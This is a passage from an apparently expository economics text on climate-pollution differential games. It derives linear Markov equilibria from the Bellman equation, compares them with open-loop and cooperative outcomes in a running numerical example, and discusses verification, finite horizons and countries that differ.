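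In the running example the first equation is 3p² + 0.15p − 0.045 = 0, with the roots 0.1 and −0.15. Taking the positive one gives q = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and c = 0.5 × (−0.5)/0.1 = −2.5. Hence

V(x) = −0.05x² − 0.5x − 2.5 and a = 0.5 − 0.1x.

Each country's emissions fall to zero at a stock of 5. Above that, both countries emit nothing, and V follows a different formula that joins the quadratic smoothly. Total emissions equal decay when 1 − 0.2x = 0.05x, so the steady state is x = 4, where each country emits 0.1. The gap between the stock and its steady state halves about every 2.8 years.

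We can check the solution by substituting it into the Bellman equation. At x = 2, each country emits 0.3, its current payoff is 0.3 − 0.045 − 0.09 = 0.165, the stock rises at 0.5 a year, and V′ is −0.7. The right-hand side is therefore 0.165 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.185, and the left-hand side is 0.05 × (−3.7) = −0.185. For any stock x, both sides equal −0.0025x² − 0.025x − 0.125.

Adding up discounted payoffs directly gives a second check on V(0), without the Bellman equation. From a clean atmosphere, the rule produces the path x(t) = 4(1 − e^(−0.25t)), and each country's payoff at date t is −0.265 + 1.08e^(−0.25t) − 0.44e^(−0.5t). Discounting at 0.05 and summing over all dates gives −5.3 + 3.6 − 0.8 = −2.5, which is V(0). The payoff is positive for about the first five years and negative afterwards. Both countries would do better if neither emitted anything, since each would then receive zero.

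Dockner and Long obtained the two-country solution by the same matching. In the symbols used here, their coefficient and steady state are

p = ⅓[√((δ + ρ/2)² + 3γ) − (δ + ρ/2)] and x = 2α(ρ + δ + p) / [(δ + 2p)(ρ + δ + 3p)].

The first is the positive root of the quadratic above for N = 2. With the example's numbers, the second is 0.4/(0.25 × 0.4) = 4. De Zeeuw gives the solution for any number of countries and writes the coefficient of x² as â, so p = −2â.

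### Why p must be positive

The negative root also satisfies the Bellman equation. In the example, p = −0.15 gives q = 0.857 and the rule a = 0.143 + 0.15x, so each country emits more as the stock grows. Starting from zero, the stock changes at the rate 0.286 + 0.25x and grows without limit. It passes 40, the long-run level under business as usual, within 15 years.

The corresponding value function is V(x) = 0.075x² − 0.857x − 2.245. A country starting in a clean atmosphere would not actually receive the −2.245 this function gives, which is higher than the −2.5 from the positive root. A country's payoff never exceeds 0.5 a year, so its discounted total cannot exceed 0.5/0.05 = 10, yet this function passes 10 at a stock of about 20 and keeps rising. *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game* (Rowat, 2007) uses this contradiction to discard the rising line in a two-country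 greenhouse-gas game with the same structure.

Dockner and Long choose the positive root to make the steady state stable. The negative root makes the stock grow so fast that each country's total payoff is minus infinity. Instability alone would be a questionable reason to reject that root, since a country that discounts the future might tolerate a slowly growing stock. If all countries use a line with coefficient p, the distance between the stock and its steady state grows at the rate −(Np + δ), which equals ρ/2 when p = −(ρ + 2δ)/(2N). At that value of p, the left-hand side of the quadratic equation is −(ρ + 2δ)²/(4N²) − γ. This is negative, so the value lies between the two roots, and the negative root, being lower, makes the stock grow faster than ρ/2. Damage depends on the square of the stock, so it grows faster than the discount rate ρ, and discounted damage grows without limit.

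Infinite losses make the ordinary definition of a best reply too weak. If country 2 follows the rising line in the example, the stock explodes even if country 1 emits nothing, so country 1's total is minus infinity under every plan. Every plan is then a best reply, including the rising line, and two countries that both follow it would count as being in equilibrium even though they ruin each other. Rowat avoids this by comparing running totals. Under the *catching-up criterion*, a plan is optimal if, for any alternative plan and any positive margin, its total up to date T is no more than that margin behind the alternative's at every sufficiently late T. The rising line fails this test. Once the stock passes 5.7, a country following the line emits more than 1, and emissions beyond 1 reduce even its own benefit. If it capped its emissions at 1, it would avoid that loss and slow the growth of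 damage, so its running total would be ahead from then on.

Jaakkola and Wagener rule out infinite losses by limiting emissions to between 0 and α. In the example, a stock that starts below 40 can then never rise above it. They exclude the rising line with a different argument. A country emits α only if extra carbon does it no harm, meaning V′(x) ≥ 0. But they prove that V never rises with the stock in equilibrium, so V would have to be constant wherever the countries emit α. This is impossible because their benefit is the same at all these stocks, while the damage increases with the stock.

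The derivation assumed that identical countries use identical rules. Two countries might conceivably follow different straight lines, with coefficients p₁ and p₂. Bressan and Nguyen (2016), in *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, match coefficients for two players without assuming symmetry. Applied to the basic model, their equations for the two slopes are

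p₁² + 2p₁p₂ + (ρ + 2δ)p₁ = γ and p₂² + 2p₁p₂ + (ρ + 2δ)p₂ = γ.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂ + ρ + 2δ) = 0, so the slopes are either equal or add up to −(ρ + 2δ). In the second case the stock moves away from its steady state at the rate ρ + δ, which is again faster than discounting can offset. Apart from the cut-off at zero, the line with the positive root is therefore the only linear equilibrium of the two-country model.

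### Why solving the equation is not yet a proof

The false solution shows that a function can satisfy the Bellman equation at every stock without being the payoff from any strategy. The equation relates the value now to the value a moment later, so a mistaken belief about the distant future can be carried back through every earlier moment without violating it. Similarly, the price of an asset that never pays a dividend can keep rising because each buyer expects to sell it for more.

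A *verification theorem* gives conditions that exclude such cases. Suppose that the other countries follow the equilibrium rule, and let country i use any emissions plan whatever. By the Bellman equation, ρV is at least as large as the current payoff plus V′(x)dx/dt, and the two are equal only if the country's emissions attain the maximum. Multiplying by e^(−ρt) and adding up from now to date T gives

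(discounted payoff up to T) ≤ V(x₀) − e^(−ρT) V(x(T)).

If the last term vanishes as T grows, no plan earns more than V(x₀). The equilibrium rule attains the maximum at every moment, so it earns exactly V(x₀) and is a best reply. The requirement that the discounted value of the final stock go to zero is called a *transversality condition*, and it supplies the information about the distant future that the Bellman equation lacks. With the positive root, the stock approaches 4, V approaches −5.3, and e^(−0.05T) × (−5.3) goes to zero. With the negative root, V grows roughly in proportion to e^(0.5T), which is ten times the discount rate, so its discounted value does not go to zero.

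Huang's version of the theorem assumes that V is bounded, so the last term vanishes for every plan. (Huang prints the first inequality the wrong way round, but the conclusion is correct.) A quadratic V is unbounded because it falls without limit as the stock grows. Huang argues that in linear-quadratic games V stays bounded along the optimal path. That is enough to show that the equilibrium rule yields V(x₀), but the proof must also cover plans that follow other paths, including reckless ones.

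In the basic model, we can close this gap by ignoring plans in which a country emits more than α. A country never gains from such a plan, because cutting emissions back to α would raise its benefit and lower the stock at all later dates. Under any other plan, the stock never exceeds the larger of its initial level and Nα/δ, and V is bounded for stocks between zero and that limit.

Bressan and Nguyen prove the result without a limit on emissions, for games whose costs grow at least with the square of the state. If the discounted final value comes arbitrarily close to zero at some sequence of dates, the inequality can be applied at those dates. Otherwise, the value stays away from zero from some date on, so the square of the stock must grow at least as fast as e^(ρt). The discounted damage then does not fade, and its sum over all time is infinite, which makes the plan infinitely bad. Their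 theorem also requires the equilibrium rules to lead to a single stable steady state, which the positive root ensures.

In the linear equilibrium, a country's loss from departing from its strategy can be calculated. At any stock x below 5, emitting a instead of the equilibrium amount φ(x) lowers the right-hand side of the Bellman equation by exactly (a − φ(x))²/2. The country's total loss is the discounted sum of these amounts along the resulting path. If country 1 never emits anything while country 2 follows 0.5 − 0.1x, the stock rises from zero to 3.33 instead of 4, and country 1's payoff is −3.21, which is 0.71 less than in equilibrium. If both countries abstained, each would gain 2.5 relative to equilibrium.

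The steps above assume that the value function V has no kinks. According to Jaakkola and Wagener, when rules may jump, it is not enough for V to satisfy the Bellman equation wherever it has a derivative, because the equation does not constrain V at the jumps. They add conditions there. For example, if a country can hold the stock at a jump forever, the value at that point must be at least what the country would get by doing so.

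They also show that when the parameters make the rising line cross zero at a positive stock, the falling line, cut off at zero, is the only continuous symmetric equilibrium. In the running example, the rising line equals 0.143 at zero stock, so this result does not apply, and by Rowat's results there are other continuous equilibria with curved rules.

### The cooperative solution

Full cooperation is a problem with one decision-maker, and the same method solves it. Because the benefit of emitting has diminishing returns, the best way to share any total is equally, so the countries need to choose only one number a. Let V now stand for the value of cooperation to each country. Its Bellman equation is

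ρV(x) = max { αa − a²/2 − γx²/2 + V′(x)[Na − δx] }.

The difference is that a now appears N times in the motion of the stock, because all countries move together. The maximum is at a = α + NV′(x), so a cooperating country compares its benefit with the shadow cost to all N countries. Substituting this and guessing V(x) = −Px²/2 − Qx + C leads to

- N²P² + (ρ + 2δ)P − γ = 0
- Q = NαP / (ρ + δ + N²P)
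- C = (α − NQ)² / (2ρ)

The positive root is again correct. The steady state is Nα(ρ + δ)/(N²γ + δ(ρ + δ)), which de Zeeuw obtains from the maximum principle. Dockner and Long's cooperative value function is for both countries together, so its coefficients are twice those given here.

In the running example, P = 0.089, Q = 0.390 and C = 0.481. Each country follows a = 0.219 − 0.178x until the stock reaches 1.23, where a falls to zero.

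| | Full cooperation | Linear equilibrium | Business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's emissions in a clean atmosphere | 0.22 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Steady-state stock | 1.08 | 4 | 40 |
| Each country's emissions at the steady state | 0.027 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Each country's payoff from a clean atmosphere | 0.48 | −2.5 | −230 |

Self-interested countries that look ahead avoid most of the loss under business as usual, but they still end up with almost four times the stock they would have under cooperation. If they start with clean air, each country would gain about 3 from cooperating, the equivalent of six years of the highest possible benefit.

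The cooperative value function also shows how much a country can gain by cheating. In a clean atmosphere, a cooperating country emits 0.22 because it counts a shadow cost of 0.39 for itself and the same for its partner. If it briefly counts only its own cost, and both countries follow the cooperative rule afterwards, its best choice is to emit 0.61. During the lapse, it gains at a rate of 0.39²/2, or about 0.076 a year.

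With a single country (N = 1), the Bellman equation and the maximum principle give the same steady-state stock of 2 in the example. The Bellman equation gives p = 0.15, q = 0.6 and the rule a = 0.4 − 0.15x, while the maximum principle gives the stock as 0.1/(0.045 + 0.005). With two countries, the Bellman equation leads to a stock of 4, compared with 2.11 in the open-loop equilibrium. The gap comes entirely from each country expecting the other to react to the stock.

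## How reacting to the stock changes emissions

In the linear equilibrium of the running example, the stock settles at 4 and each country emits 0.1 a year. Suppose country 1 then emits one extra unit of carbon and returns to 0.1 a year afterwards. Natural decay removes the extra carbon at 5 per cent a year. Country 2 also observes the higher stock and, under its rule a = 0.5 − 0.1x, cuts its emissions by 0.1 a year for each extra unit in the air. The extra carbon therefore disappears at 15 per cent a year. After five years 47 per cent of it remains, compared with 78 per cent if country 2 had followed a fixed timetable of emissions. In the long run, country 2's cuts offset two thirds of the extra unit and natural decay removes the other third.

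Country 1 keeps the whole benefit of the extra unit, while country 2 gives up some of its own benefit by emitting less in response. The extra unit therefore harms country 1 less than it would if country 2's plans were fixed. Country 2 is in the same position, so both emit more. According to De Zeeuw, this partial offset is why the linear equilibrium is more polluted than the open-loop one. Dockner and Long describe the reverse case, in which one country drastically reduces its emissions, the stock falls, and the neighbour responds to the cleaner air by producing and emitting more. They call this a *strategic externality*, to distinguish it from the harm that the carbon itself does to the other country.

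### The offset as extra discounting

For identical countries that follow a rule φ(x), the equation for the costate λ = V′(x), with the others' reactions included, is

dλ/dt = (ρ + δ − (N − 1)φ′(x))λ + γx.

In the linear equilibrium φ′(x) = −p, as long as emissions are positive. The shadow cost is then

−V′(x₀) = ∫ e^(−Rt) γx(t) dt, with R = ρ + δ + (N − 1)p.

Impatience and natural decay, ρ + δ, enter R as they do the open-loop shadow cost. The other countries' cuts add (N − 1)p to R and work in the same way as decay, because they leave less of the carbon in the air at later dates. Jaakkola and Wagener call the corresponding factor the *effective discount factor*. In general, it varies along the path with the slope of the rules.

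In the running example R is 0.2, while a country that took its neighbour's emissions as fixed would use ρ + δ = 0.1. At the steady-state stock of 4, marginal damage is 0.18 a year, so the shadow cost is 0.18/0.2 = 0.9. Each country emits until its marginal benefit falls to 0.9, at a = 0.1. At the lower rate, with the stock constant at 4, the shadow cost would be 0.18/0.1 = 1.8. A country that used this shadow cost would stop emitting, because even the first unit of emissions is worth only 1.

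Country 1's rule also reacts to the stock, but its slope does not appear in R because country 1 has already chosen its best emissions. A small change in them therefore brings it no gain or loss, to a first approximation. A small change in country 2's emissions does affect country 1, because country 2 did not choose them for country 1's benefit.

The size of the reaction depends on the same calculation. If all countries react, an extra unit of stock today leaves e^(−(δ+Np)t) units at date t, and each of these raises marginal damage by γ. Discounting at the rate R and adding up gives the increase in the shadow cost, which is p:

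p = γ / (ρ + 2δ + (2N − 1)p).

This equation is the quadratic for p from the previous section, rearranged. When countries react more strongly, the shadow cost rises less with the stock, so each country has less reason to react. In the example, the two sides are equal at p = 0.1, since 0.045/(0.15 + 0.3) = 0.1.

### Ranking the outcomes

At a steady state with shadow cost γx/R, each country emits α − γx/R, and total emissions equal decay when N(α − γx/R) = δx. Solving for the stock gives

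x = Nα / (δ + Nγ/R),

which rises with R. With R = ρ + δ, this is de Zeeuw's formula for the open-loop steady state, and with R = ρ + δ + (N − 1)p it is the formula for the linear equilibrium. Under full cooperation each country counts the harm to all N, so the shadow cost at the steady state is Nγx/(ρ + δ). Dividing the rate by N has the same effect, so R = (ρ + δ)/N. Business as usual corresponds to an infinite R, because countries disregard all damage.

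With at least two countries and p positive,

(ρ + δ)/N < ρ + δ < ρ + δ + (N − 1)p.

With more than one country, the steady-state stock is therefore lowest under cooperation, higher in the open-loop equilibrium and highest in the linear equilibrium, whatever the other parameters. With one country, all three are the same. De Zeeuw proves the same ranking by comparing the fractions directly.

| Running example | Full cooperation | Open loop | Linear equilibrium | Business as usual |
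|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate R at the steady state | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | infinite |
| Steady-state stock | 1.08 | 2.11 | 4.00 | 40 |
| Each country's payoff from a clean atmosphere | 0.48 | 0.12 | −2.5 | −230 |

In this example, reacting to the stock lowers payoffs more than failing to count damage abroad does. Each country's payoff falls by 0.37 from cooperation to the open-loop equilibrium, and by another 2.6 from there to the linear equilibrium. A country's yearly benefit is higher at the linear steady state than at the open-loop one (0.095 against 0.051), but so is its yearly damage (0.36 against 0.10). The proof above ranks only the stocks. The payoffs in the table are discounted sums along each path, and their order could in principle differ for other parameters or starting points.

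### More countries and more patience

The effect of the number of countries depends on what else changes with it. One way to increase the number is to add countries identical to the first two. Another is to divide a world of fixed size into more countries, so that the total damage from a given stock and the total benefit from given total emissions stay the same. In the second case, each country has the benefit αa − Na²/4 and the damage γx²/N, which gives the basic model when N = 2.

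| Number of countries | Countries added: open loop | Countries added: linear | World divided: open loop | World divided: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 4.00 | 2.11 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 7.24 | 4.88 | 8.16 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 10.6 | 8.70 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 2.22 | 33.9 | 29.4 | 30.2 |

Adding countries hardly changes the open-loop stock, but the linear stock grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of countries, N. Each country reacts less to the stock, but the combined reaction of the others, (N − 1)p, rises from 0.1 with two countries to about 1.5 with a hundred. If a world of fixed size is instead divided into more countries, the combined reaction falls to about 0.01 and the two equilibria converge. Both also approach business as usual, because a small country bears only a small part of the damage.

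Open-loop and Markov equilibria might be nearly the same when players are small, because the others would react little to one player's deviation. Fudenberg and Levine (2008) investigate when this is true. In the climate game, it is true if each country is a small share of a world of fixed size. A hundred countries of the original size don't meet this condition, because each still adds as much carbon as before and all the others respond to it.

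The gap between the open-loop and linear stocks is smaller when countries are less patient. With two countries and a discount rate of 0.01, the open-loop stock is 1.29 and the linear stock is 3.37, or 2.6 times as much. At a discount rate of 0.2, they are 4.88 and 6.23. Impatient countries already give little weight to later damage, so further discounting has less effect, and they also react less strongly to the stock. The linear equilibrium stays far from cooperation even when countries are very patient. As the discount rate approaches zero, the linear stock falls only to 3.21, while the open-loop stock falls to 1.08 and the cooperative stock to 0.55.

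The effect is smaller with more realistic numbers than in the running example. Jaakkola and Wagener calibrate the same model to carbon dioxide, with five identical major powers, a discount rate of 1.5 per cent and natural decay of 0.1 per cent a year. With their parameters, the formula above gives a steady state of 1.0 trillion tonnes of carbon under cooperation, 3.6 in the open-loop equilibrium, 3.7 in the linear equilibrium and 10 under business as usual. The other countries' reactions raise the effective rate only from 1.6 to 1.7 per cent. Most of the excess carbon comes from countries ignoring the harm they do to one another, which they would also do under timetables.

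Jaakkola and Wagener find that, in the calibration, the linear equilibrium achieves a little more than half of the possible gain from cooperation over business as usual, compared with 99 per cent in the running example, where unchecked emissions are ruinous.

### The same path at a higher discount rate

If reactions work like discounting, open-loop plans with a higher discount rate should be able to reproduce a Markov perfect equilibrium. Long, Shimomura and Takahashi (1997), in *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games*, prove this for games with one stock in which every player's rule is proportional to the stock. Economists had already observed in various examples that users of a common resource conserve more under open-loop plans, but apparently nobody had proved this in general.

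Their class requires that doubling the stock and all actions also doubles the rate at which the stock changes, and multiplies each player's payoff by a fixed factor between 1 and 2. A player's payoff may depend only on the stock and the player's own action, and no limit on the actions may bind. For any such equilibrium they construct a second game, identical except for the discount rates. To player i's rate they add

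−Σγⱼ ∂g/∂cⱼ, with the sum taken over the other players,

where γⱼ is the share of the stock that player j uses per unit of time (not the damage parameter), and ∂g/∂cⱼ is the effect of j's action on the growth of the stock. The path of the original equilibrium is an open-loop equilibrium of the second game. When players extract a resource, ∂g/∂cⱼ is negative, so the addition is positive.

Suppose two users share a stock that does not regrow, each gets a payoff equal to the fourth root of what it extracts, and both discount at 5 per cent. In the Markov equilibrium, each extracts 10 per cent of the stock a year. Under timetables, each would extract 3.3 per cent, the same as if they chose jointly, so the reactions cause all of the overuse in this example. Users with timetables would extract as fast as the Markov players if their discount rate were 15 per cent, which is the original 5 per cent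 plus the other user's 10 per cent extraction rate.

Long and colleagues give a second version that adds the extra rate to the stock's decay instead of to the players' discount rates. If the resource in this example also decayed at 40 per cent a year, users with timetables and the original discount rate would extract 10 per cent of whatever remained. Long and colleagues also prove a converse, that under certain conditions an open-loop equilibrium becomes a Markov perfect equilibrium when the discount rates are lowered by the right amount. This can save work, because open-loop equilibria are usually easier to compute.

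The basic climate model is not in their class. Its benefit αa − a²/2 does not scale in the required way, and its rule has an intercept, so countries do not emit in proportion to the stock. The equivalence still holds, because a straight-line rule has a constant slope, which keeps the term (N − 1)p the same at every date. From any stock below 5, two countries that discount at 5 per cent in the linear equilibrium produce the same path as two countries that discount at 15 per cent and follow timetables. The open-loop formulas with ρ = 0.15 give a steady state of 4 and a speed of approach of 0.25, as in the linear equilibrium. Payoffs differ between the two games, because countries in the first still discount later damage at 5 per cent.

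### Does the ability to react do harm?

Long and colleagues point out that a government could reasonably favour policies that make open-loop plans credible, and that preventing the players from observing the stock would be enough to do this. According to de Zeeuw, economists for some time shared the underlying view that commitment to a fixed plan would be better for everyone, and that the Markov perfect equilibrium was worse but more realistic.

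Ignoring the stock would hurt countries if it changed unexpectedly, but in the running example only a very large shock would outweigh the advantage of ignoring it. If a release of carbon lifts the stock from 2.11 to 2.5, countries that keep to their old timetables get −1.37 each, whereas in the linear equilibrium each would get −4.06 from the same stock. The stock would have to jump to about 6.9, more than three times its planned level, before countries did better under the linear rules. A much smaller shock would tempt each country to abandon its timetable, so the comparison matters only if something binds countries to their timetables.

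The extra pollution arises because each country anticipates the other's response to the stock and takes advantage of it, not simply because countries react to the stock. Countries that kept recalculating their open-loop plans would react slightly more strongly than countries in the linear equilibrium, but they would still settle at 2.11 because neither would expect the other to react.

Anticipating each other's reactions can also restrain players. Figuières (2004), in *Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games*, studies two players who each build up their own stock and whose payoffs are quadratic in both stocks. The result depends on the coefficient of the product of the two stocks. If it is negative, each player invests less when the other's stock is larger, and the linear Markov equilibrium is further from cooperation than the open-loop one. If it is positive, each invests more when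 the other's stock is larger, and the Markov steady state lies between the open-loop and cooperative ones. If it is zero, the Markov and open-loop equilibria coincide. Reinganum (1982), in *A class of differential games…*, had already identified games with an equilibrium in which players do not react to the state, even though they may.

The climate game belongs to the first case. If we write the carbon stock as the sum of each country's contribution, x = x₁ + x₂, the damage γx²/2 contains the term γx₁x₂. Damage reduces the payoff, so the coefficient on x₁x₂ in the payoff is −γ.

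An arms race that van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw analysed in 1990 belongs to the second. A country's security depends on the difference between its own weapons and the other country's. If it arms, the other responds by arming too, which removes some of the security it gained. Countries that can observe each other's weapons therefore accumulate fewer of them than countries with fixed plans, although if they cooperated they would run their stocks down to zero. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw concluded that an arms treaty should allow countries to monitor each other.

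Figuières models two jurisdictions that invest in public infrastructure useful to both, where each gains more from its own investment when the other has built more. In this case, the ability to react makes both jurisdictions better off. In the numerical example, each ends up with a stock of 15 under timetables and 24 under Markov rules. The cooperative level is 60 (Figuières prints 120, but the paper's own formula gives 60).

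These results apply to linear equilibria, but the climate game also has non-linear ones. Where a rule makes emissions rise with the stock, φ′(x) is positive, which lowers the effective rate below ρ + δ and increases the harm that a country's own emissions do to it. De Zeeuw (2018), in *Dynamic Games of International Pollution Control*, reports that the open-loop equilibrium is better than the linear one, but that a non-linear Markov equilibrium of the same game is better than both.

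## When a quadratic value function is enough

The quadratic guess for the value function works because of five features of the basic model. The stock changes linearly, payoffs are quadratic with diminishing returns to emitting, no limit on emissions binds along the path, the chosen root keeps the stock bounded, and the game has no final year. If any of these is missing, the straight-line rule is wrong or economists have to find it another way. Countries can differ, but their differences make a limit on emissions much more likely to bind.

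### Linear motion and quadratic payoffs

Suppose natural sinks remove a smaller fraction of the carbon when the stock is larger, so that decay is δx − εx² instead of δx. The Bellman equation then contains the extra term εx²V′(x). If V is quadratic, this term includes a multiple of x³ that no other term can cancel. A cubic V would have four coefficients but would have to satisfy five equations, one for each power from x⁰ to x⁴, so it would solve the Bellman equation only by coincidence.

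Damage must also be quadratic in the carbon stock, and modellers sometimes use an approximation to make it so. Manoussi and Xepapadeas (2015), in *Cooperation and Competition in Climate Change Policies*, study two countries that choose both their emissions and their use of solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Damage in their model grows with the square of temperature, but temperature rises with the logarithm of the carbon stock, so damage is not quadratic in the stock. Manoussi and Xepapadeas therefore replace the logarithm with its tangent at the pre-industrial stock. When the countries do not cooperate, the stock settles at four times its pre-industrial level, where the tangent overstates the warming since pre-industrial times by 64 per cent.

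The benefit of emitting must also be strictly concave, which the term −a²/2 ensures. Without it, the part of the Bellman equation that country i controls would be (α + V′(x))a, which is linear in a. The country would then emit as much as it could at stocks where the shadow cost is below α and nothing where it is above, so its emissions would jump between these extremes instead of falling gradually as the stock rises.

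When damage is linear in the stock, V is linear too, and the benefit can be any strictly concave function of emissions. *Equilibrium strategies in a multiregional transboundary pollution differential game* (De Frutos, López and Martín-Herrán, 2019) uses the logarithm of emissions as the benefit and still obtains exact formulas. Countries in that model emit at a constant rate, as they do in the linear-damage version of the basic model.

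### A floor under emissions

Emissions cannot be negative, and in the running example this floor binds at stocks above 5. The value function there is

V(x) = −0.15x² − 12.5/x.

The second term appears because the countries resume emitting once the stock has fallen to 5. At that point both formulas give V = −6.25 and V′ = −1, so they join without a kink.

The floor does not affect the quadratic formula at stocks below 5, because a path that starts below 5 stays below 5. If the path led into a range where the floor binds, the formula would generally fail at lower stocks too, since the value of a stock depends on the whole path that follows. With identical countries, the steady state cannot lie in such a range, because total emissions are positive at the steady state and each country emits the same amount.

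### The final year

A final year removes the choice between the two roots for p. Suppose the game ends at date T and nobody cares about the stock afterwards. The value function then depends on the date as well as the stock, and so do its coefficients p, q and c. Matching powers of x as before gives

dp/dt = (2N − 1)p² + (ρ + 2δ)p − γ and dq/dt = (ρ + δ + (2N − 1)p)q − Nαp,

with p = q = 0 at date T. An equation like the first, in which the rate of change of a variable is a quadratic function of it, is a *Riccati differential equation*. One solves it backwards from the final date.

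| Years left in the running example | Each country's emissions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.500 − 0.100x |
| 10 | 0.519 − 0.100x |
| 5 | 0.637 − 0.096x |
| 1 | 0.961 − 0.040x |
| 0 | 1 |

At the final date, the countries ignore damage and emit 1, as under business as usual. Twenty years earlier, the rule is almost the same as in the infinite-horizon game. Going backwards in time, p approaches 0.1 from any final value above −0.15, the negative root. If the countries received a final bonus that made p equal to −0.15, p would stay at that value throughout the game, and the rising line would be an equilibrium of the finite game. With a larger bonus, going backwards in time, p would fall to minus infinity within a finite number of years, so a long game would have no solution of this form.

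A changing parameter also makes the rule depend on the date. If the benefit parameter α grows over time, for example, p stays constant because its equation does not contain α, but q and c change from year to year.

### Coupled equations for unequal countries

Let country i have its own benefit parameter αᵢ and damage parameter γᵢ, and guess Vᵢ(x) = −pᵢx²/2 − qᵢx + cᵢ. It then emits αᵢ − qᵢ − pᵢx, and its Bellman equation is

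ρVᵢ = (αᵢ + Vᵢ′)²/2 − γᵢx²/2 + Vᵢ′[Σ(αⱼ − qⱼ − pⱼx) − δx], with the sum taken over the other countries.

The terms in x² give −ρpᵢ/2 = pᵢ²/2 − γᵢ/2 + pᵢΣpⱼ + δpᵢ, or

pᵢ² + 2pᵢΣpⱼ + (ρ + 2δ)pᵢ − γᵢ = 0.

There is one such equation for each country, and each contains the slopes of all the others, so economists call them *coupled*. Once the slopes are known, the terms in x give linear equations for the intercepts:

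qᵢ(ρ + δ + Σpⱼ) = pᵢ × (sum of αₖ − qₖ over all countries, including i).

Small differences in damage can have large effects on emissions. In the running example, if γ rises by about 4 per cent to 0.0467 for country 1 and falls by about 4 per cent to 0.0432 for country 2, the rules become 0.462 − 0.105x and 0.537 − 0.095x. The stock still settles at almost exactly 4, but country 1 now emits 0.04 a year and country 2 emits 0.16. When both countries emitted 0.1, each had a shadow cost of 0.9, while the first unit of emissions was worth 1. A small change in the shadow cost is therefore large compared with the difference of 0.1.

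If the differences are twice as large, with γ at 0.0484 and 0.0414, the formula makes country 1's emissions negative at stocks above 3.85, which is below the steady state of 3.99. Replacing these negative emissions with zero does not produce an equilibrium. If country 2 kept its rule, the stock would settle at 4.09, where country 1 would no longer react to small changes in the stock. An extra unit of emissions would then bring country 2 a benefit of 0.80 and future damage of 1.69, so country 2 would want to emit less.

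Manoussi and Xepapadeas's results are just as sensitive. In their benchmark with identical countries, each emits 9.89 billion tonnes of carbon a year. When warming does 20 per cent more damage to country 1 and 20 per cent less to country 2, Manoussi and Xepapadeas report that emissions fall by 216 per cent in country 1 and rise by 216 per cent in country 2. Country 1 would then remove about 11.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year from the air.

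Their figures also seem to leave out the countries' reactions to the stock, although they describe the solution as a feedback equilibrium. With their parameters, one more tonne of carbon at the steady state adds about $7.86 a year to a country's damage, and the country's marginal benefit from emitting is about $205 a tonne. The ratio of damage to benefit is 0.0383, which equals the discount rate of 0.03 plus the decay rate of 0.0083, as the open-loop condition requires. Including the other country's reaction raises this combined rate to about 0.053 and the steady-state stock from 2,383 billion tonnes to about 3,400 billion. The conclusions about geoengineering rest on a very small effect, a cooling of only about 0.01 °C in the calibrated benchmark.

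### A country that suffers no damage

The floor matters most when one country has no reason to limit its emissions. In the running example, let country 2 suffer no damage, so γ₂ = 0. It then has p₂ = q₂ = 0 and emits 1 a year at every stock. For country 1 the equations become

p₁² + 0.15p₁ − 0.045 = 0 and 0.1q₁ = 0.15(2 − q₁),

which give p₁ = 0.15 and q₁ = 1.2. Country 1's rule is therefore a₁ = −0.2 − 0.15x, which is negative at every stock.

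This is a sensible answer if country 1 can remove carbon from the air and the same quadratic formula describes the cost of doing so. The stock would settle at 4. Each year country 2 would emit 1 unit, country 1 would remove 0.8, and natural decay would remove the other 0.2.

If emissions cannot be negative, country 1 emits nothing, country 2 emits 1, and the stock tends to 1/0.05 = 20. To check that this is an equilibrium, we need country 1's shadow cost when neither country reacts to the stock. Starting from x, the stock at date t is 20 + (x − 20)e^(−0.05t), and so

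−V₁′(x) = ∫ e^(−0.1t) × 0.045 × [20 + (x − 20)e^(−0.05t)] dt = 3 + 0.3x.

The shadow cost is at least 3 at every stock, while the first unit of emissions is worth only 1, so country 1 always does best to emit nothing. Country 2's payoff does not depend on the stock, so country 2 always does best to emit 1.

Country 1's value function is still quadratic here because the floor binds at every stock, but its coefficients are p₁ = 0.3 and q₁ = 3 instead of 0.15 and 1.2. From a clean atmosphere, its payoff is −60, compared with −23.6 if it could remove carbon. Setting negative emissions to zero in the original formula would give the correct rule in this case, but not the correct value.

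### One solution, several or none

The coupled equations can have many solutions, so a modeller who finds one needs to know whether there are others. Engwerda (2016), in *A Numerical Algorithm to Calculate the Unique Feedback Nash Equilibrium*, answers this for games with one state variable and linear rules that keep it under control. The method replaces the N unknown slopes with a single number. In the notation of the climate game, let

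y = δ + ρ/2 + (sum of all the slopes pⱼ).

Each country's equation then becomes pᵢ² − 2ypᵢ + γᵢ = 0, so

pᵢ = y + √(y² − γᵢ) or pᵢ = y − √(y² − γᵢ).

The number y must be positive, since otherwise the stock would grow so fast that discounted damage would be infinite. If every country is harmed, all the slopes are then positive. The plus sign would make pᵢ at least as large as y. But y is the sum of pᵢ, the other slopes and δ + ρ/2, so it is larger than pᵢ. Every country must therefore have the minus sign, and adding up the slopes gives

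y − δ − ρ/2 = Σ[y − √(y² − γᵢ)], with the sum taken over all countries.

The left side rises with y and the right side falls, and they cross exactly once. Without limits on emissions, the basic model therefore has exactly one linear equilibrium, however many countries there are and however much their damages differ. Solving for one number is also fast. Engwerda reports computing the equilibrium for 100,000 players in under a second.

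The argument fails if the stock grows by itself. Suppose two landowners fight a pest that spreads at 25 per cent a year. Each pays a²/2 to remove pests at the rate a and suffers damage of 0.045x²/2, and both discount at 5 per cent. The equations for the slopes are the same as before, with δ = −0.25, but now three solutions bring the pest under control. Both owners can have a slope of 0.219, or either owner can have a slope of 0.3 while the other has 0.15. In the unequal equilibria, one owner removes pests at twice the rate of the other and bears twice the total cost. The other owner does less because it can rely on the first, which leaves the first with more to do.

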